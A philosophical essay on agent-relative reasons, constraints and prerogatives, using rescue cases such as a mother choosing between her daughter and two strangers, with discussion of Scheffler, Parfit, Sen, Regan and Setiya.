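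If morality follows the same pattern, Ivo does not wrong Ben by inviting Ann to breakfast when he knows nothing about the lift. He does wrong Ben if he knows about it and persuades her to leave Ben waiting, even if he thinks the walk would do Ben good. If Ben has already released her, Ivo cannot induce a breach. Courts do not normally enforce casual promises like Ann's, and a legal rule does not prove a moral one. Still, the parallel makes it easier to see how a promise can matter to outsiders without binding them to perform it. Ivo need not drive Ben to the station or check that other people keep their promises. He must only avoid inducing a breach himself, and this duty looks like a constraint. If he could prevent two breaches by persuading Ann to commit one, he would face much the same problem as she does.

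### Why not kill one to prevent two killings?

Suppose that two gunmen are each about to murder an innocent person. Nora can stop them both, but only by killing Sam, who is also innocent. Many people think that she must not do it. The argument that this prohibition is irrational runs as follows:

1. Killing an innocent person is wrong because it is a terrible thing to happen.
2. Two such killings are worse than one.
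3. If Nora kills Sam, there will be one such killing, and if she does not, there will be two. Nothing else of moral importance differs.
4. It is always permissible to bring about the less bad outcome.
5. Therefore, Nora may kill Sam.

Anyone who accepts the constraint has to reject a premise other than the third, which is part of the story. The philosopher Philippa Foot questioned whether it always makes sense to rank whole outcomes as better or worse, as the second premise requires. Scheffler replied in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985) that the puzzle comes from an everyday idea of rationality, not from a specifically consequentialist assumption. On this everyday idea, it is odd to care about preventing something and then refuse to do what would best prevent it.

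In the best-known reply, Robert Nozick argued that individuals are inviolable, and that nobody may sacrifice them or use them for other ends without their consent. If Sam freely offered to die, this reason for the prohibition would no longer apply. Scheffler answers that the gunmen's victims are inviolable too. If it is bad for someone to be used as a means, it is at least as bad for this to happen to two people. Focusing on the evil of the killer's act or on the corrupted relationship between killer and victim does not help either, because there will be two of those as well if Nora stands back. If the constraint is correct, the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to prevent killing, but Scheffler points out that saying so hardly explains why.

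Scheffler's answer defeats Nozick's reply if inviolability means that violations are very bad. But inviolability could instead be a status that depends on what others may do to a person, not on what happens to them, which would be a reason to reject the first premise. Frances Kamm, whom Voorhoeve interviewed about the ethics of harming and rescue, also grounds her conclusions in the moral status of human beings. If Nora may not kill Sam, then nobody may kill the other two for such a purpose either. The gunmen violate that status but do not take it away. If Nora may kill Sam, nobody has that status, including the people she saves.

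A critic could reply that permission to kill Sam would give everyone a different status, as someone whose life others may go to extreme lengths to protect. There is no agreed explanation of why it is better to be inviolable. But the charge of irrationality is much weaker on the status view, because Nora is not trying, and failing, to minimise killings.

Another reply gives Nora an agent-relative aim, that *she* not kill, so the gunmen's killings do not count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action notes that this aim must refer to the time of acting as well as to the agent. Otherwise Nora would have reason to kill Sam now if that would stop her from killing two people next year. With both references, she can promote the aim only by not killing now, so it is doubtful that "aim" is still the right word. Nora may also seem more concerned with keeping her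 own hands clean than with the victims.

Philosophers usually classify constraints as agent-relative, and Hammerton's form supports them, because "x must act such that x kills no innocent person" is a different rule from "x must ensure that nobody kills an innocent person". But the same encyclopedia entry gives an example that goes the other way. The principle that an act's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it contains only a trivial reference to the agent, so it is agent-neutral on Ridge's definition. It still gives nobody a reason to prevent assaults by others. Whatever the label, the difference from kinship is clear. Anyone who took Nora's place would face the same prohibition, whereas Ivo would not have a mother's reason if he took Mara's. (Whether an onlooker should hope that Nora breaks the constraint is another matter, and one that bears on the case made in *The Cost of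 Constraints* (2021).)

The puzzle may be easier to solve for promises. Scheffler counts duties to keep promises and to care for family among the constraints, but allows that they might have their own justification even if the prohibition on harming has none. One possible justification is that Ann, by promising, gave Ben a say over what she does, which she did not give the strangers' friends. Sam also has a claim against Nora, but she never gave it to him, so it still needs explaining.

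### What Mara may do and what she should do

A prerogative works in the opposite direction from a constraint, by adding to what an agent may do. In Scheffler's version, agents may give their own interests up to M times as much weight as anyone else's. An agent may do the act she prefers, P, unless some alternative A has a better overall outcome and

$$\text{net loss to others from } P \text{ instead of } A \;>\; M \times \text{net cost to the agent of } A \text{ instead of } P$$

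Let P be Mara's going to the first boat and A her going to the second. If she chooses P, two strangers die and her daughter lives, so the net loss to others is one life. Suppose that her daughter's death would be 0.4 times as bad for Mara as death is for the person who dies, and that M is 3. The right-hand side is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so Mara may save her daughter. With ten strangers in the second boat, the net loss would be nine lives and she would have to go to the second boat. Scheffler calls this kind of precision "wholly artificial", but ordinary moral thinking does seem to involve rough weighing of this sort.

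On the hybrid view, Mara may also save the two strangers instead, because producing the best outcome is always permissible. The prerogative therefore supports the claim that Mara may save her daughter, but not that she should. Anyone who thinks Mara would wrong her daughter by leaving her must also appeal to a duty of kinship.

Shelly Kagan objected that a prerogative of this kind depends on the size of a loss but not on who causes it. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Kagan argued that any M large enough to permit keeping the money would also permit killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that the two sacrifices are not equal. People usually mind giving up money they already have more than failing to gain the same amount, and an inheritance obtained by murder would probably bring fear, shame and the risk of prison. This may be true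 of most people, but it would be strange if the wrongness of killing an uncle depended on the killer's having a conscience. Scheffler also considered prohibiting people from harming others unless the harm produces the best overall outcome, which would protect the uncle but not Sam.

In *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, Bennett disputed whether prerogatives and constraints are "agent-centred" in any significant shared sense. Scheffler insists that they are, since both imply that impersonal value alone does not settle what an agent may do. But they differ in whether the agent may ignore them. Mara can ignore her prerogative and save the strangers, while Nora has to obey her constraint.

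### A grandfather on the shore and a substitute driver

If the girl's grandfather, Tomas, were on the shore instead of Ivo, a principle about saving one's own *children* would give him no reason to save her, but one about saving one's own *family* would. He and Mara would then share the aim that the girl should live, but each because of a different relation to her. If the two people in the second boat were his other grandchildren, Mara's nephews, Mara would have to choose between a daughter and two nephews, while Tomas, if he were steering, would have to choose between one grandchild and two. Although both are related to all three children, they could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

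Promises raise a different problem, because someone else can sometimes carry them out. Ann wakes up with a fever and asks Carl to drive Ben. If she promised only that Ben would get a lift, Carl can keep the promise for her. If she promised to drive Ben herself, perhaps because they wanted to talk on the way, Carl cannot keep it for her, although Ben can agree to accept Carl instead. Wagner's contract was for her own performances, so she could not have fulfilled it by sending another singer.

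If Carl says yes, he makes a promise to Ann, not to Ben. Ann can release him from it, but she will still owe Ben a lift. If Carl oversleeps, Ben can complain to Ann and Ann can complain to Carl. Ben can also complain to Carl if Carl told Ben he was coming.

Nora cannot avoid her constraint in this way by asking Carl to kill Sam. In Erle's words, "he who procures the wrong is a joint wrong-doer".

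Mara cannot transfer her relationship with her daughter to someone else, but she can ask for help. Suppose her engine fails, and Ivo now has a boat that can reach only one of the two boats in time. Mara begs him to fetch her daughter, and he promises to do so. This promise gives him an agent-relative reason to go to the first boat, though he is not related to anyone in it. Mara, but not the two strangers, can release him from it.

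## Does an impartial moral theory make the agent's identity irrelevant?

An impartial theory counts everyone's interests equally, so it might seem not to matter whether Mara or Ivo is at the helm. Such theories are usually forms of consequentialism. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) describes consequentialism as ranking possibilities from a neutral perspective, and says people can rank institutions this way as well as one person's options. Ranking Mara's options and ranking rules for all parents can lead to opposite verdicts about the same two boats.

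The word "impartial" is similarly ambiguous. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes three things it can mean: applying rules without bias, giving everyone's good equal weight in each decision, and choosing the rules without bias. A mother who saves her own child, and accepts that other mothers should save theirs, may be applying an impartially chosen rule without bias, even though she is not giving every child's life equal weight.

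### When only the outcome counts

According to act consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if the agent could have done something else with better results. Suppose that each life saved counts as 1 and that nothing else matters. Going to the first boat is then worth 1 and going to the second is worth 2. If Ivo replaces Mara, with the same abilities and the same possible results, these values stay the same, so an answerer that accepts this theory but changes its verdict has made a mistake.

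Mara and Ivo can save the same people without having "the same possible results" if a parent's care for her child is good in itself, as some consequentialists think. Suppose this care adds 0.2 to the value of a rescue, and that there is only one stranger in the second boat. Mara should then go to her daughter, since 1.2 is more than 1, while Ivo may go to either boat. They rank the outcomes the same way, but Ivo cannot produce the best one by himself, because he is not the girl's parent. With two strangers in the second boat, Mara should go to them despite the extra 0.2, since 2 is more than 1.2.

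A consequentialist might give the same answer for Mara and Ivo about whether the rescue was wrong, but different answers about whether the rescuer is to blame. Parfit imagined a consequentialist, Clare, who saves her child instead of several strangers. Clare believes that she acted wrongly but deserves no blame, because she acted from love, which it would have been wrong to rid herself of and which she could not have stopped feeling in time anyway. Mara could give the same defence, but Ivo could not, because he does not love the girl.

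Non-consequentialists can also treat the agent's identity as irrelevant. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) criticises the philosopher John Taurek for holding both that people may give priority to their own welfare and that whether someone ought to help a stranger cannot depend on what the helper in particular would lose. Suppose Mara could save a stranger's life only by losing an arm, while Ivo could save either the stranger's life or Mara's arm without losing anything himself. If Mara may keep her arm, Taurek's second belief implies that Ivo may save it and let the stranger die. This is hard to accept, and the obvious explanation is that losing her arm gives Mara an excuse that Ivo lacks, because the arm isn't his.

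### What each rescuer knows and can do

Mara and Ivo are unlikely to have the same knowledge or abilities, even in the same rescue craft. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, uses differences of this kind to answer a complaint made by Bernard Williams, among others, that consequentialism leaves too little room for special concern for family and friends. On Jackson's version of the theory, people should act on the results they can reasonably expect. An agent should choose the act *a* with the highest value of

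$$\sum_{o} P_{\text{agent}}(o \mid a)\; V(o)$$

where *P* is the probability of outcome *o*, given what the agent knows, and *V* is its value. The probabilities depend on who is acting, but the values do not.

Suppose that a frightened girl will jump into the water if her mother calls, but may cling to the boat if a stranger does. Her mother, Mara, has a 0.9 chance of saving her and a 0.4 chance of saving each of the two strangers in the second boat. Ivo has a 0.4 chance of saving each of the three. If both give every life equal weight, Mara should go to her daughter, because her expected number of lives saved is 0.9 at the first boat and 0.8 at the second. Ivo should go to the two strangers, because his expected number is 0.4 at the first boat and 0.8 at the second.

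Parents usually know what their children need, what upsets them and whether the last attempt to help them worked, but they know few of these things about strangers. Jackson argues that people can predict the effects of their actions better when they concentrate on a small, familiar group. Someone who wanted only to do as much good as possible might therefore spend much of her life looking after her own family.

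Partiality of this kind can disappear when the facts change. If Mara's only advantage were knowing a signal that would make her daughter jump, she could shout it to Ivo, and his chances would match Mara's. If Mara were a doctor who understood a stranger's illness better than her own child's, the argument could favor treating the stranger first. With a third stranger in the second boat, the expected number saved there would rise to 1.2, and Mara should leave her daughter.

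Michael Smith, in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, gives an example in which the agent has no advantage in knowledge. Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise identical, but he gives the money to his child. Jackson's argument about prediction may well explain most of what good parents do, but it cannot justify this choice, although many people would see nothing wrong with it. Hooker, too, thinks that common moral opinion requires people to favour their families to some extent even when they know equally well how to help a stranger.

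### When the best rule favours one's own child

Rule consequentialism assesses acts indirectly. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. This value is net of the burden of teaching the code. Suppose a simple code would be worth *n* once accepted, and a more demanding code *n* + 5. If the burdens of teaching them are 1 and 7, the simple code has the greater net value, *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2.

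By this measure, teaching people to care equally about everyone would be extremely burdensome, since children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others. Many utilitarians since Henry Sidgwick have also thought that people can care passionately about a few others or weakly about everyone, but not passionately about everyone. The best code would therefore probably tell people to pay special attention to their families and, more generally, to help others. The first instruction would lead Mara to rescue her daughter. Ivo has no family in either boat, so the second would lead him to rescue the two strangers. The same code, chosen by impartial reasoning, would thus give them different answers.

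It is less clear how strongly the best code would favour families. Hooker thinks people should give a benefit to their own child even when a stranger would gain somewhat more, but not that they should give their mother one more minute of happy life rather than give a stranger ten years. Many cases between these two are unclear, and a choice between one daughter and two strangers may well be among them. Rule consequentialism therefore allows the answer to change when Ivo replaces Mara, but does not guarantee that it will.

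A critic might suggest adding an exception to the rule, so that parents save their own children except when they could save more people elsewhere. With enough exceptions, the rule would always recommend the act with the best results, and rule consequentialism would give the same verdicts as act consequentialism. The encyclopedia entry replies that complicated rules are hard to teach, tempt people to find exceptions that suit them, and make others trust them less. A child who knew about this exception, for example, might reasonably doubt that her mother would save her.

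Impartially chosen rules can therefore be agent-relative, and Hooker shows that agent-neutral assessment need not be impartial. Hooker imagines someone who judges rules by how much they benefit the best songwriters, simply because they are the most admirable people. Suppose this person applied the same standard to rescues and one of the strangers was a great songwriter. Mara and Ivo would both have to go to the second boat. Swapping the agents would not change the answer, even though the standard gives less weight to the other people in danger.

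### Two parents and two doses

So far, Mara has been the only person with a choice. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, considers what happens when several people all favour their own. Suppose Mara's daughter and Lena's son each face 3 units of pain, and Mara and Lena each have one dose of medicine. Each parent can use her dose to spare her own child 1 unit of pain or the other child 2 units. The parents cannot communicate, and neither's choice will affect the other's.

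| | Lena treats her own son | Lena treats Mara's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara treats her own daughter** | Each child is spared 1 | The daughter is spared 3, the son 0 |
| **Mara treats Lena's son** | The daughter is spared 0, the son 3 | Each child is spared 2 |

Whatever Lena does, Mara's daughter is spared one more unit if Mara keeps her dose (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2). The same is true of Lena and her son. If each parent does the best she can for her own child by keeping her dose, each child is spared 1 unit, but if neither keeps her dose, each child is spared 2.

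Parfit concludes that common-sense morality is "directly collectively self-defeating". Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, reports that this means that if everyone successfully follows the theory, the aims it gives each person are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. Mara's aim is that her daughter suffer less, but when both parents pursue their aims, her daughter suffers more. This objection goes beyond the consequentialist's complaint that the children suffer more in total.

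The case of the two boats is different. If Mara saves her daughter and the two strangers drown, the outcome may be worse overall, but she has achieved her own aim. Nobody else is making a choice that could have helped her daughter more. Parfit's argument therefore gives Mara no reason to leave her daughter for the strangers.

Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality where it defeats itself. Ideally, everyone should do what best achieves the aims of each, so Mara and Lena should treat each other's children. When some people may not cooperate, each person should do her part if she believes that enough others will. Hammerton explains in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020) that "enough" means the smallest number, *k*, at which those who cooperate achieve their own aims better than if nobody had cooperated. For Mara and Lena, *k* is 2.

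In larger groups, *k* can be well below the total. In one of Parfit's examples, poor fishermen are overfishing the stocks that feed their children. Suppose there are ten fishermen. When one limits his catch, his own children lose 1 unit of food, but the recovering stocks give every family 0.25 units. If *m* fishermen hold back, the children of each gain 0.25*m* − 1 units. This is first positive when *m* is 5, so *k* is 5. If all ten hold back, every family gains 1.5 units. Yet each fisherman could gain another 0.75 units for his own children by fishing freely while the others held back, so love for his children would not be enough to make him cooperate.

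Critics replied that common-sense morality needs no such revision because it already contains rules or assumptions that keep these cases from arising. Hammerton attributes this argument to Bart Gruzalski, Arthur Kuflik, Lanning Sowden and Kieran Setiya, and notes that Parfit made a significant concession to such critics in 1986. Rules about promising could do this. If Mara and Lena could talk, ordinary morality would encourage them to promise to treat each other's children, and then require them to keep their word. Parfit recognised this, which is why the parents in his example cannot communicate. The critics' reply is convincing for neighbours who can make a deal, but for strangers who can't, it needs something more, such as a duty of fairness.

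Parfit also argued that common-sense morality goes wrong because it takes account of the effects of each person's act but not the effects of what people do together. Jackson disputed this argument, and Parfit later came to think it was mistaken. The numbers in the table do not depend on the argument, but without it there is less reason to think they are evidence of an error in common-sense morality rather than merely the result of an unlucky situation.

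Consequentialism may be indirectly self-defeating. If everyone always tried to do the most good, people might lose the attachments that make their lives worth living, and the results could be worse overall. Smith thinks this is the best way to understand the complaint about family and friends. Parfit replied that consequentialism would then tell people to have other motives, so it would not fail on its own terms.

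### Three questions about the same rescue

The questions "What should she do?", "What should we all do?" and "What rule should we adopt?" can have three different answers, as Parfit's most extreme case shows. Two parents who cannot communicate each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of her own children or three of the other's. On common-sense morality, each should presumably save one of her own. If both do so, two children live, but if both save three of the other's, six live, so that is what they should *all* do. But Parfit did not conclude that people should become the kind of parents who could do this. It is better, on the whole, that parents love their children, and parents who do may find it impossible to let their own child die to save three others. A rule that everyone should learn to overcome that love might do more harm than good.

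Someone answering the first question takes other people's behaviour as given, while someone answering the second assumes that everyone in the group will try and succeed. Someone answering the third must allow for people who forget, misunderstand or refuse to follow the rule, which is why the encyclopedia's version of rule consequentialism assumes that about 90% of people, rather than everyone, accept it.

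A rescue service has to ask the third question. Suppose it is choosing between "relatives first" and "most lives first" for cases where one boat holds a relative of the helmsman and the other holds two strangers. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people has a one-in-three chance of being saved under the first rule and a two-in-three chance under the second. Even parents who would save their own child at sea might vote for the second rule. The service would also have to consider whether crews would obey that rule and whether people would still volunteer.

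Hooker adds that people in official roles must often be impartial in ways that private individuals need not be. The head of an aid agency must consider everyone's welfare equally, and a judge must not decide a case in favour of a cousin. Hooker quotes the philosopher John Cottingham, who explains that officials hold the resources they control in trust and cannot give them to their favourites. If Mara is on duty in the service's launch, she may have to go to the second boat, even if she would have been free to go to the first in her own craft. The answer would then be the same if Ivo were on duty in her place.

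A legislator might reach a different rule. There is a good case against punishing parents by law for saving their own child, since such a law would be cruel and would probably deter very few of them, but that does not settle whether Mara did the right thing. The rescue service could also avoid the problem by requiring crew members to hand over the helm when their own relatives are in danger. Its managers could adopt that rule while believing that Mara has a special reason to save her daughter, since that reason makes her likely to disobey an order to go to the second boat.

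## If a parent should save her own child, what should a bystander want and do?

Unlike a rescue service, which can choose its rule in advance, Ivo is already on the shore and has no orders to follow. Suppose he has concluded that Mara ought to save her daughter and leave the two strangers. He still has to decide what to hope for as she sets out, whether he may help or hinder her, and what he would do if he were steering the boat. What he should shout to her is a separate question, because advice has its own purposes.

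| Question for Ivo | Extra premise that would make his answer follow Mara's duty |
|---|---|
| What ought Mara to do? | None, since he has already made this judgement |
| What should he hope she does? | People should want others to do what they ought to do |
| May he help her, or hinder her? | Her reasons are also reasons for him to support her |
| What should he do at the helm? | Her reason does not depend on being the girl's mother |

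Without these premises, Ivo can judge that Mara ought to save her daughter and still hope that she turns towards the strangers, because two people would then live instead of one. He can leave her mooring rope alone because he thinks it wrong to force a mother to abandon her child, while knowing that he would steer for the strangers himself. Some people will find these attitudes cold, but they are consistent.

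Nagel allowed that what we judge a person should do can differ from what we hope will happen. In a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that ethics is concerned with what should happen and also, independently, with what people should or may do. The encyclopedia adds that someone might reject the idea of a reason for something to happen, arguing that every reason must be a reason for somebody. This objection doesn't undermine Ivo's hope, since he can ask what *he* has reason to want.

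Even if Pettit is right that judging an act right gives a person a reason to prefer it, that reason may be too weak to make a bystander hope for the act he judges right. Suppose that each life counts as 1 and that being the girl's mother adds 2 for Mara, so her reasons favour the first boat by 3 to 2. Ivo has no such tie, so his reasons favour the second boat by 2 to 1. If he also gives a value of 0.5 to Mara's doing what she ought, the second boat is still ahead by 2 to 1.5, and he should still hope that she goes there. He should hope for what he judges right only if her doing right matters more to him than an extra life. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, considers stipulating that one person should directly value another's acting rightly, but dismisses the idea as "too gimmicky".

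### Does Mara's reason give everyone a reason to help her?

A stronger premise is that reasons are essentially shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a reason for one person to do something as essentially shared if it is equally a reason for anyone to promote that person's doing it. If Mara's reason to save her daughter were essentially shared, Ivo would have as much reason as she does to see that she succeeds. He should then presumably untie her rope and be glad when she reaches the girl.

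The premise still wouldn't settle what Ivo should do at the helm. It gives him a reason to promote *Mara's* saving her daughter, which he cannot do by saving the girl himself. At most, he should take Mara aboard and let her steer.

Nagel's early argument for a premise of this kind starts from resentment. As Korsgaard (1993) reconstructs it in *The Reasons We Can Share*, someone who is tormenting a stranger should imagine a stranger tormenting him. He would resent this as well as dislike it, and his resentment would include the thought that his dislike gave his tormentor a reason to stop. But to a stranger he is just some person. If he expects strangers to respond to his reasons, he must think that a person's reasons have force for others simply because they are a person's reasons, and so that other people's reasons have force for him.

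The argument is most convincing as an argument against interference. If Ivo were absent-mindedly standing on Mara's rope, she would certainly resent his refusal to move, and her need to leave seems a good reason for him to step aside. It is less clear that she could resent a stranger for declining to spend the afternoon helping with one of her projects.

Nagel came to think that some reasons do not carry over to other people. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so without giving anyone else a reason to help. If people could create reasons for everybody just by wanting things, a man could control how a university campus looked after his death by wanting his statue there. Nagel put special obligations to one's children in the same category. A parent can treat her own child's happiness as the most important thing in the world without thinking that the child is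 objectively more important than any other.

Korsgaard replies that such reasons usually have two parts. Someone with an ambition to write a good book on Kant's ethics thinks that somebody should write one, and she wants to do it herself. Other people can agree that the book should be written, but only she, and perhaps her friends, need care who writes it. Korsgaard thinks love is similar, in that a person thinks someone should make her loved one happy and very much wants to be the one who does. If she tries to stop anyone else from doing it, her love has become perverted.

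Ivo can share Mara's reason to want someone to save the girl. He already had that reason, as anyone would, and he has the same reason to want someone to save each of the strangers. The account therefore explains why Ivo should care about the girl, and why Mara would be wrong to push away another rescuer who could reach the girl sooner. But because Ivo cannot share Mara's special relation to the girl, the account gives him no reason to side with Mara against the strangers.

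Korsgaard also makes a more ambitious argument in the lectures published as *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), where she compares reasons with the meanings of words, which nobody can keep private. Someone who hears her name called already has a reason to stop, if only for a moment, and cannot treat the call as mere noise. But a listener can understand a reason without acquiring it. When Mara tells Ivo "That's my daughter", he can understand why she is going to the first boat without coming to have her reason himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reasons that people can communicate from reasons that oblige others to help, and warns that the word "share" makes it easy to confuse them.

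There is also an objection to using essentially shared reasons to defend partiality. Suppose the strangers' mothers are on the shore too, begging anyone who passes to save their children. If Ivo shares Mara's special reason, he also shares theirs. By the earlier numbers, helping Mara would count for 3 and helping the two other mothers for 6. When everyone shares everyone's partiality, it largely cancels out, and the choice again depends on how many children can be saved.

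Korsgaard would reject this sum because she denies that values can be added across persons. On her view, each person's happiness is good for that person, but the total is good for nobody. Ivo would then lose his original reason for hoping that Mara turns to the second boat, which was that two lives are worth more than one. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, objects powerfully that if killings cannot be added, an outcome in which a million people are killed is no worse than one in which a single person is. Few people watching a shipwreck could believe the same of drownings.

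### Sen on doers, viewers and self-evaluation

The verdict can differ between Mara and Ivo because of who acts, who judges, or both. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen named these possibilities in *Rights and Agency* (1982). Let *J*(*v*, *d*) be the verdict, from viewer *v*'s position, on whether *d* may steer for the first boat, where the act is described without saying whose daughter is in the boat.

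| Kind of relativity | Verdicts that differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doer relativity | *J*(Ivo, Mara) and *J*(Ivo, Ivo) | Ivo judges that Mara may go to the first boat but that he may not |
| Viewer relativity | *J*(Mara, Mara) and *J*(Ivo, Mara) | Mara judges that she may go, and Ivo judges that she may not |
| Self-evaluation relativity | *J*(Mara, Mara) and *J*(Ivo, Ivo) | Each judges only her or his own act, and only Mara says yes |

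In this example, one pair of verdicts cannot be the only pair that differs. Each of the three verdicts is yes or no, so either all three agree or one differs from both of the others.

The rule that parents should save their own children produces doer relativity and self-evaluation relativity. Mara and Ivo agree that Mara may go to the first boat, and Ivo says that he may not. Appraiser relativism, on which the truth of a moral judgement varies with the person making it, could instead produce viewer relativity and self-evaluation relativity, if Ivo denied that either of them may go. The remaining combination, doer relativity and viewer relativity, occurs when Mara and Ivo each say "I may" but Ivo says that Mara may not, so that he claims a privilege and refuses it to her.

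Regan points out that these relativities appear only when the act is described neutrally, as in "help Tommy". If the instruction is "help your own child", two fathers who help different boys are doing the same thing. But Sen's scheme does not guarantee that such a redescription is available. A theory might require Jones to value wilderness and Smith to ignore it and value energy-intensive activities, with nothing about either man to explain the difference, in which case the theory would not be universal.

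If we know how Ivo judges Mara's act and his own, we can answer the first and last questions in the list about him. We cannot infer from these judgments what he should hope for, because hope concerns outcomes.

### Better relative to Mara, worse relative to Ivo

Sen suggested that the value of an outcome could also depend on the evaluator's position. On a theory of this kind, which Regan calls evaluator-relative, every agent must bring about the best outcome, but agents may rank outcomes differently. The earlier numbers then become two rankings:

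| | The daughter lives | The two strangers live |
|---|---|---|
| Value relative to Mara | 3 | 2 |
| Value relative to Ivo | 1 | 2 |

If rankings of outcomes may vary between agents, a theory can keep the simple consequentialist instruction to do what is best and still let Mara save her daughter. James Dreier has argued that any moral theory can take this form.

The theory has awkward results for Ivo, though. Like Mara, he must do whatever is best by his own ranking, so if he could stop her from reaching the first boat and make her go to the second, he would have to, even though the theory requires her to go to the first. Regan calls this "compulsoriness". A theory of rights can leave people free to pursue different projects without getting in each other's way, but a theory that gives them conflicting goals and requires them to promote those goals in everything they do obliges them to come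 into conflict. Adding a rule against interference would solve the problem for Ivo, but it would mean giving up the idea that outcomes alone determine what people should do.

A deeper objection is that "good relative to Mara" has no clear meaning. In Regan's example, a man's hated uncle is about to discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease but dies and leaves him a fortune. People might call the death good from the nephew's point of view, but they would mean that it served his interests, which isn't the moral sense the theory needs. Mark Schroeder developed a related objection in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and "Good"* (2007). The claim that people may always do what is best sounds compelling when "best" has its ordinary meaning, but it loses that appeal when philosophers replace "best" with a technical term.

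Sen's defence was an analogy with Mount Everest, which can be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east. Both judgements can be objective. Regan accepts this about Everest, because the mountain looks different when different patterns of light reach the two places. But when Jones calls his son's broken leg a terrible thing and Smith thinks the same injury not so bad, he argues, no difference in "moral light" explains how both could be right.

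Regan then tries three readings of the idea, and each one leaves a problem. On one, Mara's position entitles her to say simply that the daughter's survival is the better outcome, and Ivo's position entitles him to say the opposite. Ivo must then say that Mara acted rightly but produced the worse result, and he can't explain why she acted rightly by using a ranking he thinks is wrong. On another, "good relative to Mara" applies only when people assess Mara's own acts. The phrase would then mean little more than "what Mara is supposed to bring about", and would not explain why she should bring it about.

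On the reading that Regan thinks Sen intends, every judgement of value is relative, as with Everest. Mara can then truly say both that her daughter's survival is better relative to the girl's mother and that the strangers' survival is better relative to someone with no ties. Regan asks why Mara should act on the first fact and not the second. She could answer "because I am her mother", which seems a perfectly good answer. But then her tie to her daughter explains what she should do, and the relative value adds nothing.

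Regan admits that this last argument is weaker than the other two and might seem to beg the question. The closest he can come to making sense of relative value is the thought that a father *ought to care more* about his son's broken leg than a neighbour should, but he sets this aside as a different idea. It is probably the better one, because we can understand that Mara should prefer one outcome and Ivo another without appealing to a special kind of goodness.

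### What to hope for when one killing would prevent two

Kieran Setiya's *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) is about what people should prefer. It defines consequentialism by two theses, which *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) quotes. One is that people should choose an action whose consequences they should prefer to those of every alternative. The other is that what they should prefer does not depend on any description that refers to them in particular.

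Setiya rejects what most philosophers had assumed, that a consequentialist of this sort must tell Nora to kill Sam to prevent the gunmen's two murders. He argues that, as a rule, if it would be wrong to harm one person to benefit others, people should not want anyone else to do it either. Ivo, watching from across the street, should therefore hope that Nora does not shoot Sam. If Nora and every onlooker should share this preference, it is agent-neutral, and Nora acts on it by leaving Sam alone.

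*Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) finds Setiya's argument convincing on this point. The definition of consequentialism is more doubtful, and *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* calls it both too strong and too weak. It allows someone who prefers two murders to one to count as a consequentialist, which would certainly surprise most consequentialists.

The claim about onlookers comes at a price. Count each of the gunmen's killings as a loss of 1 and Sam's killing as a loss of *c*. If Ivo should prefer that Nora stands back, then

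$$c > 2$$

If Nora kills Sam but the gunmen shoot their victims anyway, the loss is *c* + 2, which is more than 4, or more than twice the loss if she had done nothing. Yet the only difference is that Sam is dead too. With five gunmen instead of two, *c* would have to be more than 5. This is one way to understand the charge in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) that constraints trivialise killing, because the murders Nora could have prevented seem to count for too little.

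A defender of constraints might avoid this result by saying that only Nora should prefer to stand back, while Ivo should hope that she does wrong and kills Sam. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* rejects this reply, which does put Ivo in a strange position, since if Nora hesitated, he would be hoping that her conscience failed. Still, a famous case from Bernard Williams suggests that the reply has some merit. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills one. Some people think that Jim should refuse, but it is easy to imagine one of them being relieved to learn that he shot. Part of the explanation may be that Jim's victim would have died anyway, which isn't true of Sam.

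Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints. In their notes, they accept that what an agent must do is closely linked to what others should morally prefer her to do, with a possible exception for some acts beyond the call of duty. In one case they discuss there, however, the agent-neutral reason derives from an agent-relative one. If Nora's case is similar, Ivo should hope that she spares Sam *because* she must not kill him, so Ivo's preference cannot be what makes the killing wrong. Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-Neutral Deontology*, argues more generally that a morality with such prohibitions need not be agent-relative.

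None of this settles what Ivo should hope in Mara's case. Setiya's claim concerns harming one person to benefit others, and Mara harms nobody by leaving the second boat, though she fails to save two people. If she has a duty to save her daughter, the link that Cox and Hammerton accept would give Ivo a moral reason to prefer that she fulfill it. If she is only permitted to save her daughter, the link gives him no such reason, and he can hope she saves the strangers without hoping she does wrong.

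### Helping someone whose permission is hers alone

Suppose Mara's engine has died and the current is carrying her towards the second boat. If she keeps drifting, she will save the strangers. Ivo, on the pier, could throw her a line and pull her round to her daughter instead.

Scheffler's prerogative lets Mara give her own interests up to *M* times the usual weight, but Ivo has no interests of his own at stake to multiply. If he throws the line, one more person will die than if he refuses, and he loses nothing by refusing. His own prerogative therefore does not permit him to throw it, even though Mara would be permitted to row to her daughter if she had oars. To justify helping her, he would need a duty of hers that outsiders may support, or a tie or promise of his own.

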